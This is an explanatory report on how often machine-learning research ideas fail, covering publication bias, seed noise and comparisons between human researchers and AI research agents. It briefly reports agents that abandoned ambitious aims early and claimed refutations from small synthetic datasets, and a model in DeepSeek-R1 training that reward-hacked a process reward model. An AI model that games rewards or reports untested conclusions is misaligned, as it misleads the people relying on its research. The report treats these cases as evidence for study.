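# How often human machine-learning research ideas fail, and how to compare that with AI research agents

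## What counts as an idea, a failure and a base rate

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get better at a task by training on data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, its data or its training procedure, trains one model with the change and one without, and compares the scores. Theory usually offers only hints about which changes will help. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) says that many promising ideas prove ineffective in practice, and that researchers usually can't find out which without implementing them.

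How often human research ideas fail became a pressing question when AI agents began to do research. A research agent is a language model (a program that generates text and code) running in a loop, in which it proposes an experiment, writes the code, launches it, reads the result and starts again. The common complaint is that agents carry out research well but are bad at choosing what to research. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) says that they can edit code and run jobs, and that the harder part is deciding what to run next and what to abandon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed both results and rejected them. Zhong,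 Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared agents' proposals with papers that human researchers went on to publish, and found that experts judging blind marked the agents down most on expected success. However, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the best model outdid their human experts on fixed problems with a clear score.

The complaint lacks a human failure rate for comparison. If nine in ten of an agent's ideas fail, that is damning if human researchers' ideas fail half the time, but ordinary if theirs fail just as often. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) collected 415 small experiments that agents had proposed, had other agents attempt every one, and lists the missing human baseline among its limitations. Published papers don't reveal the human rate either, because they mostly report the ideas that worked.

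The missing number is the base rate, which is the share of ideas in a defined group that fail. It estimates how likely an idea is to fail when nothing else is known about it. The rate depends on what counts as an idea, what counts as a failure, and where the counting starts, and each of those choices can change it a lot.

### From a thought to a method in use

In this report, an idea is a proposed method or hypothesis specific enough to test. "Make training faster" is a goal, and "use more of the mathematical structure of the model when updating it" is a direction that covers dozens of methods. "Replace the standard update rule with this one, at these settings, and the model will reach the same score on a quarter less data" is an idea, because an experiment could show that it is wrong. The direction may still be sound if that idea fails. The distinction also affects the failure rate, because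 a researcher who logs ten variants of a method as ten ideas will report a different rate from a colleague who logs them as one. Agents may also do better at one level than the other. Zhong and colleagues found that agents' proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the motivation than on the concrete approach and the research plan.

Most ideas start as a brief note, and many are dropped at that stage because somebody finds an older paper that already did it or spots a flaw. Those that survive get a pilot, a cheap test to show whether a bigger one is worth the money. Kanke calls this a minimum viable experiment and allowed each one at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. A full experiment costs far more because it needs larger models, several benchmarks, repeated runs and a fair comparison with the existing method. The next stage is the paper, and whether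 reviewers accept it depends a good deal on luck. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The last stage is adoption, when people with no stake in the idea start using it.

An idea can stop at any of these points. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* treats a project as a set of somewhat independent steps, each with its own probability of success. If the steps are fully independent, the project's chance of success is the product of those probabilities. A project with four steps, each with a 70% chance of success (an invented figure), would have only a 24% chance of succeeding, even though each step is likely to succeed.

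### The ways an idea can fail

The plainest failure is an idea that does no better than the baseline, the existing method it is meant to improve on. Even this depends on how well the baseline was tuned, because an idea that beats a poorly tuned baseline might not beat a well-tuned one. The best-documented case concerns optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, and a series of papers has claimed that newer ones train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) took an AdamW training recipe that many of those papers had used for comparison and tuned only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. This made AdamW up to twice as fast. None of the ten alternatives tested was more than 1.4 times as fast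 as a properly tuned AdamW.

A gain can also be too small to tell from chance. A number called the random seed determines a model's random starting values and the order in which it sees the training data. Changing only the seed changes the final score, and the size of that change is the noise floor. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and saw accuracy differences between their training recipes. They spent weeks building five more training datasets to improve the results before they measured the noise floor. When they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been trying to explain was smaller than that 7.7-point spread.

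Suppose a new idea had scored 74 on the same test. Next to the run at 68.7 it is a five-point breakthrough, and next to the run at 76.4 it is a step backwards. The cure is more runs, and it gets expensive. With a standard deviation of σ between seeds and a true gain of Δ, the number of runs that each method needs is roughly

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

for a 90% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points (from three runs, so the estimate is itself shaky). Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. A gain inside the noise floor may therefore be perfectly real, and "failed" in such a case means only that nobody has shown it to work.

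The noise floor depends on the measurement as much as on the method. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines it by training several models with the same configuration, averaging each one's score over its last few saved copies, and taking the standard deviation across models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and substantial swings remained even when the data order was fixed. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is much steadier. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), its standard deviation across seeds was about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters. An idea could therefore produce an improvement larger than the noise in loss but too small to distinguish from noise on a benchmark.

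Some gains are real on small models but shrink on large ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best new optimizers beat AdamW by a factor of 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A researcher who tested only the small size would record a success, while a company that trains models hundreds of times larger might find no gain worth the effort of switching.

A sound idea may also fail because it was executed poorly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested several of the same optimizers and found that the speedup depended on the settings. When they rescaled the learning rate and a related setting correctly for each model size, the speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled them wrongly, it disappeared. Small errors matter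 because loss falls slowly as computing power increases. They estimate that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the computing an approach seems to need. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accepts that differences in tuning AdamW can shift the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, but still favours a real gain that shrinks with scale, possibly to zero. A lone researcher whose idea has failed will usually have less evidence than these well-resourced groups for deciding whether the idea or the code was at fault.

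Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, describes first-hand failures that are hard to classify. Chan once spent a month on tree-shaped language models, on the theory that language is tree-shaped. Most of the month went on software trouble, but the idea was also wrong, which Chan thinks a few toy tasks would have revealed much earlier. Another project relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions, and it came to nothing after several months. A colleague later found that many of the published algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems. The project's outcome alone could not show whether the idea was bad or was decent but relied on a faulty algorithm.

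If failure means falling short of a stated standard in a test, an idea that somebody abandons for lack of time or interest has no result and has not failed. Chan dropped one paper after a conference rejected it for lacking a study with human subjects, which Chan did not want to run, so nobody learned whether the idea was any good. Counting abandoned ideas as failures raises the failure rate, while leaving them out probably lowers it, since people are quicker to drop ideas that already look weak.

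Finally, a result can be correct and go unused. Some new optimizers still show a gain after careful testing, but Wen, Hall and colleagues could name only one notable large model, Kimi K2, whose developers had switched to one. Several of these ideas had succeeded if success means beating the baseline, but most had not if it means changing what people do, at least by late 2025.

### One researcher's year, counted four ways

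A hypothetical researcher notes down 12 ideas in one year, pilots 6 of them, turns 3 into full projects, launches 200 training and evaluation runs along the way, and publishes 1 paper. The hit rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and whoever calculates it chooses which attempts to count.

| Denominator | Attempts | Hit rate with one paper as the success |
|---|---|---|
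| Ideas noted | 12 | 8% |
| Ideas piloted | 6 | 17% |
| Full projects | 3 | 33% |
| Runs | 200 | 0.5% |

All four figures are correct, though the largest is 67 times the smallest, and they can be misread in different ways. The hit rate of 8% per idea noted does not mean that 92% of the ideas failed, because six of the twelve were never tested. The hit rate per run is a poor measure of the ideas, because many runs repeat an experiment with another seed, tune the baseline or track down a bug. If the researcher became more careful and ran five seeds instead of one, the hit rate per run could fall to a fifth of its value with no change in the quality of the ideas.

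The numerator also depends on what counts as success. The two unpublished projects may also have beaten their baselines, but the researcher ran out of time that year to publish them. If beating a baseline counts as success, three ideas worked and the success rate over pilots is 50%. If an idea succeeds only when someone uses it, and nobody ever uses any of these, the rate is zero.

### A failed idea can be a good choice

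Even an agreed hit rate would not measure a researcher's judgment, because some successes are worth more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two projects cost the same. One has a 60% chance of cutting training costs by 2%, and the other has a 10% chance of cutting them by 30%. The expected savings are 1.2% and 3%. A researcher who always picks the second kind of project fails nine times in ten but, over enough projects, saves much more than a colleague who always picks the first. The essay *Lean Research* makes the related complaint that many projects have no chance of real success because they do not aim high enough.

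Some failed experiments are also more informative than others. In Kanke's study, each agent committed in advance to a threshold that its experiment had to pass. Among the experiments that AI reviewers judged sound, half of those that missed the threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. Passing also depended heavily on the threshold the agent chose. Four proposals on one paper tested the same claim, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. The three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, but the one with a threshold of 8 failed.

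That pattern held more widely. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, tended to set stricter tests, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, against 52% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the OpenAI models proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the source paper in a way that was not obvious, which a comparison of pass rates alone would miss. The reviewers more often recommended a larger study for the Anthropic models' experiments, so neither group was clearly better. The agents' own rankings also suggest that predicting which experiments will pass is a different skill from knowing which are worth running. Their first choices passed in 47% of cases and their last choices in 29%, but the first choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI models supplied all the labels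 of soundness and value.

Good research habits can even raise the failure count. Chan advises testing as early as possible for anything that could make a project fail. A researcher who does this will have more failed ideas per year than one who spends months on a single doomed plan, but will have put much less work into each.

Two studies measure judgment without counting failures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers, though this measure is only as reliable as the experts' own judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing it takes to reach a given result. A model or a human expert proposes the experiments, the same coding agent implements them for both, and a wasted experiment only uses up part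 of the 40 hours of processor time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). The problems were supplied in advance and gave quick feedback, so the study did not test skill at choosing what to work on.

The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are a useful check on the original complaint. The agents, running on the older Claude Opus 4.8, proposed directions much like those of the human authors. They then claimed to refute them using small hand-made or synthetic datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and used less than half of their model credits. A tally would count those directions as failed ideas, even though the agents never tested them properly.

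## How publication hides the ideas that failed

Most failed ideas are dropped before anyone submits a paper about them. A researcher runs a pilot, sees no gain and starts on something else, and hardly anyone hears of it. If the idea looks worth saving, the researcher keeps changing it until some version works, and the paper describes that version. The abstract mentions the benchmarks on which the method won, while the other results tend to be put in an appendix or left out. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers judge a paper's worth by its method's performance because performance is much easier to measure than significance or relevance. Positive results may also get more attention after publication. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) found that papers in psychology,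 health and related fields were cited more when their findings were more positive.

### The success rate a reader sees

Let p be the share of tested ideas that work, a the chance that a success reaches print, and b the chance that a failure does. Out of all tested ideas, a fraction pa become published successes and a fraction (1 − p)b become published failures. The share of successes among the published ideas is therefore

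pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 10 of 100 tested ideas work, and researchers publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers see 6 successes and 18 failures. The apparent success rate is then 25%, while the true rate is 10%. If researchers publish only 0.6% of the failures, readers see 6 successes and, on average, about half a failure, so the apparent success rate is 92%.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. The odds of success among published ideas equal the odds among tested ideas multiplied by a/b, which gives these apparent success rates:

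| True success rate (p) | Successes 3 times as likely to reach print | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

When about nine in ten published ideas worked, the success rate among all ideas could still be high or low. It could be one half if publication filters out failures moderately (which gives 91%), or one tenth if it filters them out severely (92%). Counting papers can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to measure either how strong the filter is or how many ideas fail.

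### Some of the published successes are false

The first formula assumes that researchers can tell a success from a failure. Noise makes that unreliable, so a second formula is needed for the share of positive findings that are real. Let α be the chance that a useless idea passes the test anyway, and β the chance that a good idea fails it. The chance that a good idea passes, 1 − β, is the power of the test. Even if every positive finding reaches print, the share of them that are real is

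p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.10, a power of 0.8 and the usual α of 0.05, 64% of positive findings are true. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are good and 80 of those pass the test, while 900 are useless and 45 of those also pass. So 45 of the 125 positive findings are false, even though every researcher ran a single honest test.

Few researchers run a single test, however. They try a method with several settings, or on several datasets, and report the best result. If a useless idea gets k independent chances, the probability that at least one of them passes is 1 − (1 − α)^k. Extra tries also help the good ideas, which almost always pass at least once, but they help the useless ones far more:

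| Variants tried | Chance that a useless idea passes | Share of positive findings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |

With enough variants, the share falls to the base rate of 10%, and a positive finding carries no information. Real variants of one idea are similar, so their results are correlated and the share falls more slowly than in the table. But readers can't correct for this decline unless they know how many variants were tried, and the paper usually describes only the one that performed best.

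The usual α may also be too low for machine learning. If a researcher trains each method once and counts any higher score as a win, an idea that has no effect wins about half the time. At a base rate of 10%, at most 18% of the wins would then be real. Not every comparison is that careless, but Karl and colleagues cite an assessment of machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle in which several winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

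### Two researchers with three papers each

The same filter makes researchers look like better judges of ideas than they are. Suppose one researcher has a hit rate of 10% and tries 30 ideas, while another has a hit rate of 30% and tries 10. If they publish all their successes and none of their failures, each can expect three papers. The chance of publishing exactly three is 24% for the first and 27% for the second, and the chance of publishing none is 4% and 3%. The two differ mainly in their number of failures, on average 27 for the first and 7 for the second, which readers never see.

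False positives make the comparison worse. With a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05, each researcher publishes an average of 2.4 papers from the three good ideas. The first researcher adds 1.35 false positives from 27 bad ideas, and the second adds 0.35 from 7. The first, who is the weaker judge of ideas, therefore averages 3.75 papers to the second's 2.75, but only 64% of the first researcher's published findings are real, compared with 87% of the second's. Anyone who ranked the two by number of papers would get the order wrong, at least until somebody retested the published methods.

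An AI agent's complete log includes the failed ideas that publication leaves out. If three of the agent's 30 ideas worked, a reader of the log sees all 30 and concludes that the agent has poor judgment, while a human researcher with the same success rate has three papers and a decent reputation.

### How strong the filter is in other fields

Measuring a and b directly requires a list of studies that existed before the results came in. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, got theirs from Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They tracked what became of 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies that had left no visible trace.

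About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results, where the data did not support most of the hypotheses. Null results made up 22% of the studies but less than 10% of the published ones. This was mainly because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, not because reviewers rejected them. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. Of 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had written nothing, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication, and 9 had turned to other projects. Two of the 26 later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, so the published record shows a success in place of the original failure.

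*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) looked at later projects from the same programme and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than in the decade before. (The "file drawer" is the traditional name for where such results end up.) In medicine, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

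In a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and if the plan passes review, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

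Part of that gap probably reflects differences in the research itself, since researchers may choose registered reports for replications of findings they doubt or for hypotheses they expect to fail. O'Mahony partly controlled for this by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers, and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both also counted ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan beforehand but no journal promises to publish the result.

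Parapsychology is almost a control group, because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. *Registered reports* compared 60 parapsychology papers and found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were statistically significant, against 8.4% in registered reports. The second figure is close to the 5% expected from chance alone, which falls within the figure's margin of error (4.0% to 16.8%).

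These studies disagree about the size of the filter. The tracked experiments put successes at about 3 times as likely as failures to reach print, and the antidepressant trials at about twice as likely. If the registered reports showed psychology's true success rate, the gap between 44% and 96% would imply a ratio of about 30. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, arrive at 10 to 100 for political science. They had a language model read 101,475 articles and found that fewer than 2% of the abstracts of statistical papers reported only null results. To work out how many there should be, they assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses were true, that the average test had a power of 25%, and that α was 5%. A test should then come out null with probability

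1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

On those assumptions, a study whose five main tests all came out null had about a 4% chance of being published with any of those null results in its abstract.

The disagreement makes sense because the studies measure different things. The ones that tracked a list of studies mostly counted failures that were never published. The larger ratios also include failures that were published as successes, after the researcher tried another analysis or moved the disappointing tests out of the abstract. The ratio for political science depends on assumptions about statistical power and how many hypotheses are true, which nobody can check directly, though Briggs and colleagues found strong selection across the range of assumptions they thought reasonable.

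The largest count is the least informative about failure rates. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over the abstracts of almost 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of those in medicine and 77% of those in the social sciences contained no statement of a null result or of no difference. This share had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as preregistration, but it rose again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao and colleagues are cautious about the cause, because a null statement in an abstract may express a finding, an expectation or a convention, and because they did not identify which papers AI had helped to write. They did rule out the simple explanation that AI polishing removes null statements, since the share of null statements did not change when they had a language model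 polish 100,000 older abstracts.

### What carries over to machine learning

The 39 million papers include none from the field of computer science, and the comparison would be awkward anyway. Bao and colleagues left computing preprints out of a related survey partly because they are rarely structured as hypothesis tests. A machine-learning paper usually claims that a method beats a baseline, so a statement that there was no effect doesn't fit naturally in its abstract.

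The percentages from psychology and political science don't transfer either, because they depend on those fields' sample sizes, hypotheses and journals. But Franco and colleagues found that researchers lose interest in null results and write nothing, which can happen without significance tests or hostile reviewers. This effect may well be stronger in machine learning. They reasoned that people who had put in the work to win a grant should be unusually keen to publish even a null result, and researchers have less reason to write up a failed pilot that took an afternoon on one graphics processor.

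Machine learning has no good equivalent of the 96% and 44% figures from psychology. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop on preregistration, but Karl and colleagues report that the practice has not caught on. They attribute this partly to the pace of the field and partly to researchers' need to change course as they go.

The most direct measurement comes from research on simulating the flow of fluids such as air and water. Engineers do this by solving partial differential equations, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the two approaches on fluids. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to outperform the standard method, 4 reported doing worse, and 2 reported similar or varied results. They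 also sampled abstracts from the wider literature on solving partial differential equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned any experimental result, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

Readers cannot tell from a 93% success rate how many attempts failed. Under the first formula, the rate would be 93% if half of all attempts succeeded and successes were about 13 times as likely as failures to be published, or if a tenth succeeded and successes were about 114 times as likely. The rate also overstates how many wins were real, since McGreivy and Hakim judged that most of the 76 articles had used a weak baseline.

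They then tested whether researchers leave out unfavorable speed results. The physics-informed neural network, a popular technique, is far slower than standard methods on this kind of problem, and they argue that researchers who use it know this. They compared the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods with a random sample of 60 articles that used the slower technique on similar equations. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, both groups would mention it about equally often. In the first group, 80% of articles mentioned speed in the abstract, compared with 8% in the second. Only 12% of the second group mentioned it anywhere.

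That tenfold difference is the best figure available for machine learning, but it measures only what researchers leave out of papers they publish and doesn't cover projects that never became papers. Researchers in the second group may also have omitted the speed comparison because everyone already knew the answer, or because they wanted the technique for something else. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and make no claim about machine learning outside their area. We can only guess how strongly publication filters out failed ideas for training language models.

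This filter may also affect AI research agents, because they learn from published papers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. If the literature presented 92% as successes and 36% held up, the gap would be 56 percentage points, and a model that relied on the published rate would greatly overestimate a new idea's chance of success. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that human authors predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and that all 26 language models they tested did so even less often. They offer the training data as one possible explanation. This finding does not show whether the gap makes models overrate research ideas. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes to test that by asking models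 to predict the outcomes of finished clinical trials.

### Whether failed ideas should reach print

The obvious remedy is to publish failures, and Karl and colleagues argue for doing so in machine learning. They argue that when researchers don't know what others have tried, they waste time and computing power on the same dead ends. And when only improvements get published, people who must publish regularly avoid risky ideas. Some negative results have also led to better methods. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described why recurrent neural networks, an early design for text and other sequences, had trouble learning from events far back in a sequence. That work led to long short-term memory, a design that solved much of the problem.

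Lee also argues that leaving failed results unpublished made sense when finding someone else's failed attempt took more work than repeating it, but that a language model can now search thousands of reports in the time a person takes to read one.

Sceptics reply that researchers often learn very little from a failed idea. The method may have failed because of a bug, poor tuning or the wrong choice of test problem, and outsiders can't tell these causes from a bad idea. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have the same weakness, since a small gain may depend on one lucky setting or a convenient choice of datasets. They want reviewers to demand careful experiments for both positive and negative results.

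They are right about the standard of evidence, but a negative result is harder to establish than a positive one. A researcher can show that a method can work by finding one configuration in which it reliably does, but showing that it doesn't work requires a search wide enough to make it plausible that no reasonable configuration would. For example, a researcher who had tried the optimizers in the previous section only with badly scaled settings would have wrongly published that they don't work.

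Lee separates failures of method, such as too small a sample, from sound experiments with a negative outcome, and puts cases where nobody can tell which it was in a third class. Lee considers the sound negatives almost always informative, but warns that publishing a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than publishing none. Lee's example of a weak candidate for publication is a preliminary computational experiment that did not converge, which is a common outcome in machine learning. To make a failed idea's result informative, a researcher would have to tune the idea as hard as the baseline, run enough seeds to rule out a gain of a stated size, and show that the same code can reproduce a known improvement. Few people will do that for an idea they have already given up on. Even in political science, Briggs and colleagues found that only 0.42% of statistical papers claimed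 in their abstracts to have ruled out a meaningful effect.

Publishing a paper for every tested idea would also strain peer review. If one idea in ten works, conferences that already struggle to find competent reviewers would receive nine papers on failures for each success. Karl and colleagues don't ask for that, and think most papers should still report improvements. Under one of their proposals, which resembles a registered report, authors would first submit the idea and the experimental setup without results, and reviewers would make an initial decision on that basis. A trial elsewhere suggests that hiding the results is not enough. Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016) quotes the editors of a special issue who sent out manuscripts without results, and whose reviewers still seemed reluctant to endorse any study that might produce a null finding.

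*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses published successes that turn out to be false. According to the paper, the big conferences have no procedure for attaching a correction to a published paper and can't compel anyone to withdraw one. Corrections end up on blogs and social media. The paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Another researcher found that a paper on a new optimizer had used a badly tuned baseline, but reported it only on Twitter because the field would not value a publication about it. The proposed track would give such work peer review and the standing of a main conference.

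The track would improve the quantity in the second formula, the share of published findings that are real, but do little about the first. A refutation needs a published target, so failed ideas that were never published would stay hidden. The track might also introduce its own selection bias, since a refutation of a prize-winning paper is more interesting to read than a report that a minor result is slightly weaker than claimed.

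The sceptics' objection is also much weaker when the aim is only to find the base rate. Someone who wants to try an idea again needs to know whether a bug caused the failure, but a count of how often ideas fail in ordinary practice can include the failure either way, because bugs and poor tuning are part of research for both people and AI agents. Such a count needs only one line per idea, not a paper, to record what the researcher tried, what result would have counted as success, how much tuning the idea got and whether it passed. The researcher has to start that line before knowing the result, or the records will be subject to the same selection as published papers.

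## What researchers, laboratories and companies record about failed ideas

Hardly any machine-learning group publishes a log of its failed ideas. Some of what researchers know about their own failures becomes public through interviews, technical reports and company accounts, but none of these gives a trustworthy failure rate for research ideas. The closest figures come from web companies such as Microsoft and Airbnb, which test product changes in controlled experiments and can count every test.

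### Estimates from memory

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Noam Shazeer of Google said that if an idea in machine learning seems certain to work, "then it has a 2% chance of working if you're brilliant". Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

Shazeer was counting single ideas but didn't define "working". The conversation was about how a company could use a huge number of AI researchers to find the next breakthrough, which is a much higher standard than beating a baseline. Shazeer also had a reason to pick a low number. Shazeer was arguing that laboratories have plenty of computing power and might find something amazing if they tried a thousand or a million ideas, which is more persuasive if nearly all ideas fail. But the number could instead be too high, because a researcher who tests ideas quickly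 probably forgets many of the failures.

Taken literally, 2% means one success per 50 ideas on average. If the ideas are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 51% for 35 ideas and 87% for 100. How bad that is depends on how long each test takes. A researcher who tested one idea a week would wait about a year, on average, for each success. Shazeer thinks a researcher with a tidy codebase can get from an idea to first results in a day, at least on small models. At that pace, the average wait would be ten working weeks.

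Patel also asked how often improvements that work separately fail to work together, and Shazeer answered that it happens half the time. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, added that most ideas disappoint in the first experiment, so researchers don't try to combine them. He said Google's researchers try many ideas on small models, move the promising ones to medium and then large models, and add the survivors to the recipe for the next release. The 50% therefore applies only to ideas (or perhaps bundles of ideas) that had already passed several tests. Shazeer probably didn't mean his two figures to be combined, but if they described the same ideas and the same standard, about 4% of ideas would reach the combining stage and half of those would survive it.

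Jason Wei, who has worked at Google and OpenAI, counts projects instead of ideas. He writes in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can have "tens of failed projects per year" and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. With 20 failures a year and one seminal work every three years, the success rate would be one in 61, or 1.6%. This is weak evidence for Shazeer's 2%, because Wei was describing how many failures a researcher can have and still succeed, not how many are typical, and the calculation leaves out every project that was useful without being seminal. A large number of failures also suits Wei's argument that only a researcher's best few works matter.

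Lawrence Chan, whose failed projects appear above, gives no failure rate. In a review added to *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* in December 2024, Chan says only that machine learning research doesn't consistently work out of the box. Chan also writes that new researchers tend to feel that ideas are scarce, so they polish their first one for months when they could be testing several half-finished ones. This habit would keep a newcomer's count of failures low. Chan's examples are also a selected group, since they are failures that early testing would have caught.

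All of these estimates come from people with successful careers. A researcher whose first hundred ideas failed has probably left the field and is unlikely to be interviewed on a podcast. If typical researchers attempt equally hard things, their success rate could therefore be lower than the ones these speakers remember. But famous researchers may well attempt harder things, and they can admit to failures without hurting their reputations. The testimony supports the claim that most ideas fail, even for very good people, but is too imprecise to distinguish an 80% failure rate from a 98% one.

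### Failures that companies disclose

A written account of a failure at least shows what somebody tried. The Chinese company DeepSeek described two failed attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

One failed idea was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model in training also learned to get high scores without reasoning better (reward hacking), and fixing that would have required retraining the reward model repeatedly.

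The other was Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to estimate which are promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. The value model was also hard to train, so the search could not help the main model keep improving itself over repeated rounds.

These explanations are useful to anyone planning the same experiment, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If five ideas went into the finished model and these two were the only failures, 29% failed. If there were another 200 unrecorded failures, 98% did. DeepSeek's researchers probably reported these two because both techniques were popular at the time, and readers would not have asked about an unknown one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects,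 also notes that the researchers say only that both attempts came in "the early stages" of the work, not whether they came before or after R1-Zero, the first version of the model.

The paper also includes an example of how a single setting can make a method look like a failure. DeepSeek's researchers compared their own training algorithm, GRPO, with an older one, PPO, on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value of 0.95. When they raised it to 1.0, PPO came close to GRPO, though it still needed more computing.

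Model reports usually give little information even about the ideas that worked. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) and found 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. For 19 of them, the report compared the model with and without the new part while holding its size, data and amount of training fixed. For another 20, the comparison also changed other things, and for 34 there was no comparison. Only 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run. Two AI models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements on 33 of the 73 claims, so the exact split is slightly uncertain.

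Türkoğlu's count covers only what the reports include, so a company may have run a careful comparison and left it out. Readers still can't calculate what fraction of a company's ideas worked, because they don't know how many it dropped, and for about three quarters of the claimed novelties they can't tell whether the idea helped or was merely present in a model that turned out well.

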